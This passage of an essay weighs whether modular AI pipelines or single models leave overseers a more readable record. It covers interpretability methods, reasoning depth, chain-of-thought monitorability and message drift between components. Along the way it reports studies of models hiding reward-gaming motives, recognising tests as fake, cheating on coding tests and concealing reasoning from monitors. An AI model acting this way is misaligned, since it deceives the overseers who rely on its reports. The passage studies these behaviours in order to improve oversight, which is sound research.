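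The table's third row limits what critics of pipelines can claim. All 20 points come from sending the more useful fact, and a designer who counted the questions could gain them while keeping the label accurate. This works only if the useful fact has a name. In a harder task, the most useful message might be a combination of thousands of features that has no name, and the designer would then have to choose between a readable message and a better score. Experiments are needed to show how often real systems face that choice and how far their messages drift in practice.

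### Systems that became models

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collects cases in which developers turned a composite system into a single model. It counts parts as one model if they learn together in one training routine and exchange only internal representations. The cases differ in how much readable material the change removed.

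DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network that proposed moves and another that estimated the chance of winning from a position. A search program used both to look ahead. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero replaced the two networks with one and learned entirely from self-play, whereas AlphaGo had started from human experts' games. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. DeepMind merged the networks and dropped the human games at the same time, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the merger alone.

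Merging the networks removed hardly any readable interfaces. The merged network still output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win, and the search program still used both. These numbers kept their meaning because DeepMind trained the estimate to predict the winner and the move probabilities to match the moves that the search ranked highest. A developer can therefore merge components and keep a readable output, but must decide in advance what that output will predict.

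Users of earlier models got better answers by writing chain-of-thought prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and sometimes included worked examples. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way without being asked, which removed the need for a readable instruction about how to approach the problem. The model still reasoned in text, but OpenAI chose to hide that text from users. DeepSeek let users read the reasoning of its comparable R1 model.

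An ordinary retrieval system hands a written query to a retriever, which converts it into numbers and looks for documents with similar numbers. OneGen, a design by researchers with the Chinese company Ant Group, instead searches with the language model's own internal representation of the query. An overseer can read the documents that come back but can't read what the model searched for. Schiestle and Imbrie found that OneGen performed competitively on several benchmarks, but they found no evidence of wide adoption. The company Cohere combined less of the process in its Command R models. It trained them to work well with retrieved documents and to cite them, but left retrieval to separate models, so the passages and citations remained visible.

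### Agents that plan and use tools themselves

The same shift has reached agents. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveys work in which developers train a language model to do what a scaffold used to do for it. The survey defines a pipeline agent's action as a = f(π), where π is the model's policy (the probability it gives each possible action) and f is the hand-made program or prompt that constrains that policy. In a "model-native" agent, there is no f, and the model's policy is the agent's policy.

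| Ability | Earlier arrangement | After training | What an overseer can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The model translates the task into a formal language and a separate planner solves it | The model reasons its way to a plan, as in o1 and R1 | The reasoning, if the developer shows it |
| Tool use | A prompt imposes a loop of thought, action and observation | The model chooses when to call which tool, as in OpenAI's o3 | The calls and their results |
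| Long-term memory | A program stores past exchanges as text and retrieves them | MemoryLLM updates a set of internal memory values as it runs | None of the memory itself |
| Operating a phone or computer | Separate models find the buttons and read the text on screen | UI-TARS goes from screenshots to taps and typing | The taps and typing |

Reinforcement learning made this possible by getting around a lack of data. The internet holds many questions and answers but few complete records of the work between them, and paying people to write out every search and decision behind thousands of research reports would cost far too much. With reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and the developer only has to score the results. Developers have also replaced teams of models with a single model. They record several models working on a problem together, then train one model on the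 transcripts to play all the roles itself.

When a model is trained to take over a function from a pipeline, that function may or may not stay readable. MemAct trains the model to store and retrieve an agent's short-term memory through tool calls, each of which leaves an entry in the log, while MemoryLLM leaves no such entries. Sang and colleagues expect planning to become less readable. They describe reasoning inside hidden activations as a key future step because written reasoning is slow and costly, though they acknowledge that written reasoning is easier to interpret.

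The survey is better evidence of what developers are doing than of why the new systems perform better. Later agents usually had stronger underlying models as well as different training. ReTool, one of the projects the survey covers, applied the same tool training to an ordinary base model and to one that had already learned to reason. The second did better, so some of the difference in performance comes from the base model. Sang and colleagues concede that fixed workflows are more predictable and easier to debug. They also concede that training research agents on outcomes alone may reward claims that merely correlate with success, which would make fabrication worse.

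Several teams have partly returned to modular training. When one model learns to plan and to carry out the plan together, a failed tool call can make a good plan look bad, so these teams train only the planner and freeze the component that executes its instructions. AI-SearchPlanner, for example, trains a small model to direct searches and leaves the answers to a frozen large model.

Freezing the receiver also protects the interface. In the trial example, suppose the second model is frozen and always takes the slot to mean X. Accuracy would fall to 50 percent if the first model passed Y, so training would keep it passing X, which gives 65 percent accuracy. The slot's label stays correct, but the system gives up the 20 points. Teams freeze components for stability and efficiency, but they may also get messages whose meanings change less.

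### Does the movement back save narrow components?

Defenders of composite systems can reply by pointing to a cycle that Schiestle and Imbrie describe, in which a composite system inspires a better model and people then build new composite systems around that model. Once language models could pick up a task from examples in their input, developers surrounded them with prompts, retrieval systems and databases. Later models incorporated some of these additions, and developers built new ones around those models. On this view, a system built around the best single model can do more than the model alone, however capable the model is.

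Scaffolds do return, as the reply says, but the new ones seldom do the work that training absorbed. Older dialogue systems had separate modules to identify what the user wanted, manage the conversation and compose a response. ChatGPT did all of this in one model, and the frameworks built around it supplied outside data and managed its context. When models learned to choose tools themselves, developers moved from scripting those choices to building standard connections for the tools. Sang and colleagues describe this as a change from compensating for a model's weaknesses to supporting it. They expect scaffolds to eventually handle identity, communication and monitoring, though they base their timetable partly on an analogy with the history of the web.

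Some narrow components survive this process. Even a better model still needs a search index for facts newer than its training, a calculator for exact results and a payment system to move money. These tools are narrow in the strict sense, and their inputs and outputs are usually readable. The components at risk are those that exercise judgement, such as those that interpret the request, plan the work or decide which passage matters. An overseer can see what the resulting system looked up and what it did, but the decisions in between now happen inside one general model, which is also the orchestrator Ngo worried about.

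Running costs may bring back some narrower models for tasks that need judgement. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that companies will adapt a general model to a job, then compress it as far as they can while keeping performance acceptable, because a generalist costs more to run. This would suit translation but not the work of a chief executive. A commenter on the post objected that the field could have gone modular but instead had three big laboratories with three big models. The post's author replied that human assistants are generalists too, yet people still divide their labour.

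A translator compressed from a general model is still a weaker safeguard than the service Drexler described in 2019. It starts with broad knowledge and loses an unknown part of it, so a developer would have to test what remains. Most compressed models would also be made from the same few general models, so components that are supposed to check one another could share the same flaw.

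## The case that a single model can be legible enough

The argument so far rests on the assumption that overseers can't read the inside of a large network. If they could, dividing a general model's work among components would add much less. They might read the weights and activations that compute each answer, or the text the model writes before it answers. Researchers have learned to read parts of both.

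### Tracing one answer

Current language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. The other layers process the information at each position, using units called neurons. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one at a time explains little. Neurons probably respond this way because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

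In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) worked around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. A researcher can often label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. For a given prompt, the team calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the next word. They dropped the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, is a hypothesis about how the model reached that word.

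In one test, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers checked it against the original. When they suppressed the original model's Texas features and activated California ones, it answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning, and an overseer could not have learned of either route from the answer alone.

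The method can also reveal things that a model's text conceals. In one case, somebody had suggested an answer to the model, and the graph indicated that it worked backwards from that answer and invented an intermediate value to fit. In another, Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and penalised it for mentioning them. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tested, whatever the topic. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 percent. They knew which biases the training had involved, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would find a motive nobody suspected.

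The researchers estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. The substitute model never reproduces the original exactly, so each graph includes error nodes, which represent the difference and have no interpretation.

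The method also takes the attention patterns as given. A graph can show that information from one position affected the answer, but not why the model attended to that position. If a model in the blood-pressure example mistakenly read the headache row of a table instead of the cough row, the graph probably wouldn't show why. Each graph also covers a single output token, while an agent may write many thousands of tokens in one run.

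### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training update, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across the network.

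They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary networks, with almost no zero weights) that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether a piece of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention layer then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

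A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It computes how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers saw that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close nested lists wrongly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability when given the same kind of input. This is stronger understanding than a log of past runs can provide, because it let the researchers predict failures on inputs that nobody had tried.

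Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense one. If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to read but less capable. Making the network larger improves both readability and capability, but the team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever be as capable as frontier models.

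Reading the circuits takes work too. The researchers spent about a day on each one they interpreted by hand, and they chose those that looked simple. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections its main components have. The bracket circuit is much more entangled, and the team thought it would be hard to trace without already knowing what task to look for.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Findings from sparse models therefore may not carry over to the dense models that companies sell. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with mappings between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the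 type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They call this result preliminary.

The compute that weight-sparse training needs matters less for a component with one small job than for a general model, so the method may be more useful to people who want narrow components than to those who hope to interpret one large network. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models on a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

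### Concepts a model is ready to mention

Attribution graphs and sparse circuits are both meant to explain a computation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) set the more modest goal of listing the concepts a model is working with at a given moment. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations in the middle of the network affect the words the model may produce later. For each layer ℓ, they compute

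J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activations at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the activations at the last layer, at the same or a later position t′. The fraction measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t affects h_final,t′, and E averages this over positions and 1,000 varied prompts. To read a layer, the researchers multiply its activations by J_ℓ and then apply the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging over many prompts picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to output, whether or not it is about to output them in the current text.

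When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared on the list although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the researchers swapped the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, the results of the three steps, 21, 42 and 49, reached the top of the list in that order, at successively later layers.

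Combinations of the lens's word components accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations at any layer, but that share had a disproportionate effect on reasoning. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then divided it into the part the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the part the lens captures changed the answer as expected 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the rest.

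Much routine work seems to bypass these concepts. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal concept of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect an inserted French sentence, so it clearly had information about the language that the swap didn't affect.

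The most useful finding for safety is that the list can contain assessments that a model doesn't write down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on it during some safety tests. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the corresponding components, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. An overseer who read only the transcripts would have judged the model safer than it was.

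The lens has clear limits as a record. It can show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It also doesn't show how the words relate. For the drug question it might list "cough", "trial" and "five", but an overseer couldn't tell which numbers the model had subtracted. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and roughly the first third of the layers yields almost nothing readable. The researchers also can't predict whether the model will use these concepts or bypass them on a new task.

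Researchers can also use activations to build more limited tools, such as detectors that flag a failing run without explaining why it failed. All of these methods require access to the network's internals, and for most leading models only the developer has that access.

### Why long reasoning may have to pass through text

In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups argued that the structure of transformers gives us reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes it as a token, which the next forward pass reads starting at the first layer. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can hold, the model must therefore write some of the intermediate results into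 the text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect this argument to the theory of computation. Some long tasks don't need many consecutive steps. A network can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by summing them in pairs, then summing the results in pairs, and so on. Other tasks appear to have no such shortcut. Under widely believed conjectures, planning a sequence of actions with uncertain outcomes is one of them. The theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't determine how much a particular model can do in one pass. The experiments with Dallas and the three-step sum show that a model can do at least a few consecutive steps in one pass.

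Opaque serial depth measures how many operations a model can perform in sequence without producing a readable intermediate step. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. A larger model can even have a lower bound. A model they designed, which used only a fraction of its 91 billion weights for each token, had a bound of 4,096, while the same software gave 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion weights.

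Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations at each token position, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and 8,192 activations per position, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Changing the design affects the depth far more than changing the size.

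| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes each reasoning step as text | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Ten such models exchange text | Unchanged | 5,160 |
| The model runs its 60 layers ten times before each token (a looped transformer) | 10 × 5,160 | 51,600 |
| The model takes 1,000 reasoning steps in activations alone | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Doubling d would add only 240. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and depth in such models has grown slowly in recent years. A memory that stores activations between runs, as MemoryLLM does, is a greater problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the usual bounds don't apply to a model with such a memory, because it can keep processing what it has stored.

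Korbak's argument is therefore sound for the models it describes, but companies can change how models are designed. Even under the current design, the text need not accurately report anything the model can work out in a single pass.

### What models write down

In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

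These results are poor for anyone who wants a full account of how the model reached its answer. They don't contradict Korbak's argument, because adopting a suggested answer takes hardly any consecutive steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 that used tasks models could do well only by reasoning in text. In those tasks, models struggled to do well while hiding the relevant behaviour from a monitor, a person or program that reads the reasoning to look for misconduct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that further training could probably teach a model to conceal information in ordinary-looking text.

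Written reasoning may also give a monitor useful evidence even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out. For example, a programming agent that writes "these tests can't pass, so I'll return the expected values" reveals that it is cheating, even if it leaves out other parts of its reasoning.

In December 2025, OpenAI built a set of tests around this more practical standard. They measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect particular facts about a model's behaviour from a record of it. Some tests change the model's input and check whether the monitor can find evidence that the change influenced the answer. Others require it to identify how the model solved a problem, or to spot cheating on programming tasks that have no honest solution. OpenAI ran the tests with monitors that received only the reasoning, only the actions,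 or everything.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those given only its actions and outputs, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, at the scale it then used, did no material harm to monitoring. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but uses more compute in total. So even a developer who stays with a single model may need extra compute to make it legible.

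Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders don't know why, but press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that greater depth contributed to the decline. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company's current frontier models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues infer that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

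According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If looping becomes normal, other companies could take it much further, until none of the reasoning is readable. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the depth of their models. This would let outsiders see a change of design, but not every loss of readability, because under their rule text still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning has made it much less informative.

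### Part of everything, or all of the handovers

With a single model, an overseer gets a partial view of everything the network does, including steps that nobody thought to record. This view is unreliable, and its coverage is hard to quantify because the available figures (a quarter of prompts, a tenth of the variation in activations and a 25 percent rate of mentioning hints) measure different things and can't be combined. In a composite system, the overseer can read every message between components but can't see the work inside them.

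Each view helps find different faults. The headache-row mistake in the drug chain is visible at a handover, so finding it takes no special tools. A single model could make the same mistake without writing down which row it used. A specialist team would then have perhaps one chance in four of getting a useful graph, if the success rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku carried over.

Training might instead leave a model with a tendency to play down side effects. The passage, the table and the sum could all be correct while the final wording makes the risk sound trivial. The tendency would not appear in any handover between parts of the system, and an overseer might not notice it from a single answer. But the model's activations could contain evidence of it, as they did in the model that Marks and colleagues trained.

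A missing entry is also weaker evidence in an attribution graph than in a complete log. If the log contains no call to the search engine, the system didn't search, but a graph with no sign of deception doesn't rule deception out, because the sign may be in an error node or among the links that the researchers dropped. At least for now, then, studying a model's internals is better for finding leads than for ruling out problems.

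Developers can use both records. A component is often a network itself, and anyone who has its weights can apply the same methods to it. A company that assembles a system from rented models can't do this, and if the supplier hides the models' reasoning, the company has only their final messages.

A single model that uses tools also leaves a log of its calls. A composite system adds a record of the messages between components that exercise judgement, such as one that selects the trial and one that interprets it. Even a complete record of these messages helps only if the component receiving each message relies on its content.

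## Whether intermediate artifacts show what the system did

In the drug chain, the calculator has to use the numbers it receives, but the writing model can ignore the calculator's 0.05 and answer from memory. An overseer can easily read the input to each, but knows for certain where the result came from only in the calculator's case.

### Artifacts that run and artifacts that describe

Software that follows fixed rules processes programs, database queries and formal proofs, so their exact text determines the result. But a person or language model given a plan, summary or rationale may follow it closely, loosely or not at all, and a reader can't tell which from the log.

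One file can contain both kinds. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a system that improves computer programs, prints code that the system wrote while looking for faster ways to multiply matrices. Two comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips, appear above the line that sets the random starting values. One gives a reason for making the values smaller, and the other gives a reason for making them slightly larger. The line multiplies the original scale by 0.2, which makes the values smaller. The second comment may be left over from an earlier version. A reader would need the code, not just the comments, to know which way the change went.

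Running the same code twice can give different results because of unreliable tests, outside services, updated software or different hardware. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges this but points out that developers can often record these conditions, replay the run and test whether the result is stable.

Developers can also make part of a description checkable by software. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent repeatedly revises the scaffold of a coding agent. With each edit, it records the failure it is trying to fix, the suspected cause, and a prediction of which tasks will now succeed and which may break. The system keeps or undoes the edit based on the results of the next round of runs. The agent can't write to the testing program or the logs, so it can't make a prediction come true by tampering with them. But the runs test only the prediction, and an edit can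 work for a reason other than the recorded cause.

### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Most messages between language models are descriptive, so researchers have to measure whether the receiving model relies on them. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model relies more on its written steps when it works on them separately. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

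"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares ordinary chain of thought with two ways of dividing a question. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, the model also writes subquestions, but a fresh run of the model answers each one without seeing the original question. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, one run gives the year for The Shins (1996) and another gives the year for Paramore (2004). A final run receives the original question with the subquestions and their answers.

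The researchers then inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how much accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake in one step | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
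| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as subquestions alone made the answer depend much more on the steps, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't protect the model from the user's suggestion. Only answering the subquestions in separate runs reduced the suggestion's influence, and this lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A run that is asked only when The Shins formed never receives the suggestion, so it can't be swayed by it. The runs that write the subquestions and the final answer still receive it, which may explain why the suggestion still lowered accuracy by 9 points. The suggestion never appeared in any of the reasoning the researchers inspected, so an overseer reading the steps would not have noticed its influence. Anthropic later found the same problem when it tested reasoning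 models with hints.

These results support Drexler's idea of controlling what each component receives, even when the components are copies of one general model.

The mistake test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because the model wrote the rest of the reasoning after the inserted mistake. If it noticed and corrected the mistake, the test would wrongly count the step as ignored. A bad step also does more damage when the model relies on its steps. In another test of bias, where every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer, the three methods hardly differed. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also studied only one model, which is now far behind the best ones. The reason for separating the runs still applies to newer models, but the effects may differ in size.

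### Components that don't do their named jobs

A system can run a readable program and still mislead an overseer if the steps of the program are neural networks. Neural module networks translate a sentence into a program made of small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

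The program finds and counts the dogs, then counts only the black ones, and compares the two numbers. The order of the steps is fixed, but training determines what each step does. Developers usually trained all the modules together on the final answer.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did what their names suggest. The task was to decide whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, and experts marked what every module should have selected in 536 examples. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a module selects the wrong objects or misses the right ones. The highest possible score was 0.89 because the system's object detector missed some objects.

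Training on the final answer alone gave 71.2 percent accuracy, almost the same as the 71.7 percent of a single network without modules, but a faithfulness score of only 0.11. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most objects in the picture, but "count" still returned the correct number, three. It could do this because it had access to the image features and could find the objects itself.

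Modules also received information through the word representations, because language networks represent each word in a way that reflects the words around it. When a sentence mentioned llamas eating, the module meant to find llamas apparently looked for llamas that were eating. None were, so it selected nothing.

Subramanian and colleagues therefore replaced "count" with a simpler module that had no access to the image, trained "find" and "filter" on their own tasks first, and hid from each module the words it wasn't supposed to use. With all three changes, faithfulness rose to 0.47 out of a possible 1, and accuracy fell to 68.7 percent.

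The researchers also tested modules that answer questions about written passages. Giving the modules targets for their own outputs made them more faithful and left the final score about the same (65.7 with the targets, 65.3 without). In a harder test, the training questions asked only for maximums and "greater than", while the test questions asked for minimums and "less than". There, the targets raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But on the photographs, faithful modules didn't handle unfamiliar programs any better.

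Some versions that answered questions about written passages had an extra module that could skip the other steps and answer directly. Adding it raised the score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful. In current pipelines, a general language model can bypass the other components in the same way, so training may do little to make those components perform their own steps well.

### Words that change their meaning

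Plain English passed between components may not show what the system did either. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) joined a model that translated French picture captions into English with one that translated the English into German. Both had already learned translation from transcripts of talks. The researchers then trained them together, rewarding the first model only for how likely the second was to produce the correct German.

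They measured both translations with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a human translation. Higher is better.

| Further training | English message (BLEU) | Final German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models, rewarded for the German alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both models, also rewarded for likely English | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
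| Both models, also rewarded for likely English that fits the picture | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |
| A single model trained directly from French to German | No message | 30.7 |

When the models were rewarded only for the German, the final translation improved by 8 points, but the intermediate English lost more than half its score because the two models were developing their own code. An overseer would have seen the system improve while the English became a less useful record of what it did, as in the invented trial example, where the slot for randomisation came to hold another fact.

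Training only the second model produced 6.1 of the 8.2 points of improvement in German and left the English unchanged, because the model that wrote the English was frozen.

Rewarding likely English helped but didn't fully solve the problem, because a sentence can be fluent and have nothing to do with the subject. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which two models use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a reward for English that an image-matching model could connect to the right picture. In symbols, the first model's reward became

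R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(picture | English)

The first term rewards the final result, and the other two reward the message. The weights β₁ and β₂ determine how much the message counts.

The additional rewards also improved the German translations, so keeping the message readable didn't reduce performance compared with unrestricted joint training. Lee and colleagues suspect the rewards helped by ruling out many useless codes. However, every two-step system scored below the single model. The models were tiny by current standards and handled only short captions. The experiment shows that drift can happen quickly, but not how fast it would happen between modern language models.

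### Correct entries that carry extra information

An interface may not show the reason for an answer even when all its entries are correct. Concept bottleneck models use one network to predict named concepts from an input and a second to predict the answer from those concepts alone. To diagnose Parkinson's disease from motion sensors, for example, the first network might estimate whether a patient's tremors have increased. Earlier work had found that the concepts could carry extra information when both networks were trained together. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen even without joint training.

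Researchers trained one network to predict two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. They then froze it and trained a second network to classify digits as odd or even, using only the first network's two probabilities as input. They had removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. If the probabilities carried only their stated meaning, the second network would be right 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. It was right 69 percent of the time.

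The extra information was in the size of the probabilities. The first network gave a number instead of a plain "no", and that number depended on how much the digit looked like a four or a five, which happened to help separate odd digits from even ones. A log might show a 2 percent chance of a four and a 1 percent chance of a five, followed by the answer "odd". Both entries would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them why the system chose "odd".

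Joint training made the effect much stronger. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the interface had room for only two. The researchers measured the chance that the system ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. With plain true-or-false entries, this can't exceed 0.875, because in a quarter of such pairs both cases have exactly one of the two visible facts true, and the system can only guess which is which (1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875). The jointly trained model reached 0.999 by encoding the third fact in the numbers for the other two.

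Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled slot for the missing fact, but the fact didn't reliably end up there. Training the concepts to be uncorrelated also failed to stop the leak. Rounding each probability to yes or no leaves less room for extra information, although a large set of rounded concepts can still carry some. Rounding is also a useful test, because if accuracy falls afterward, the second network was probably using something other than the named concepts.

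*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) studies this leakage using information theory, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), as its title indicates, defends it. A paragraph of English can carry far more extra information than two probabilities can, but the digit experiment can't show whether language models use that capacity.

### Readable code in Google's data centres

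The strongest practical case for readable artifacts comes from AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts: a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the new versions. The programs improve over many rounds of this process.

Google used an early version to improve Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and that processing power then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that scores each available machine for a given job:

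score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the processing power the job needs divided by the processing power free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg gives priority to machines with higher scores.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 20 cores and 20 gigabytes free, so c is 0.2, m is 0.8, and the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. Borg would choose A. On B, the job would leave 16 cores but only 4 gigabytes of memory free, a combination few other jobs could use.

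An engineer can work out in the same way how the function will treat any job, including jobs that have never occurred. For example, a reader can see that the function would fail on a job that needed no processing power, because it would divide by zero.

Google developed the function in a simulator using records of past workloads and tested it on recent data that the search hadn't used. Once deployed across Google's data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the function had been in use for over a year.

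According to *AlphaEvolve*, Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the decisions. The paper reports that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Google is judging its own product, and the paper gives no score for the neural network, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference in performance was. Still, for at least one important system, the developer reports no trade-off between readable code and performance.

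Much of the benefit comes from using the language model to help write the function but not to run it. The function is narrow and only a few lines long, and the model can affect where a job goes only through those lines. Borg also considers only machines that can run the job, so a bad function could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it.

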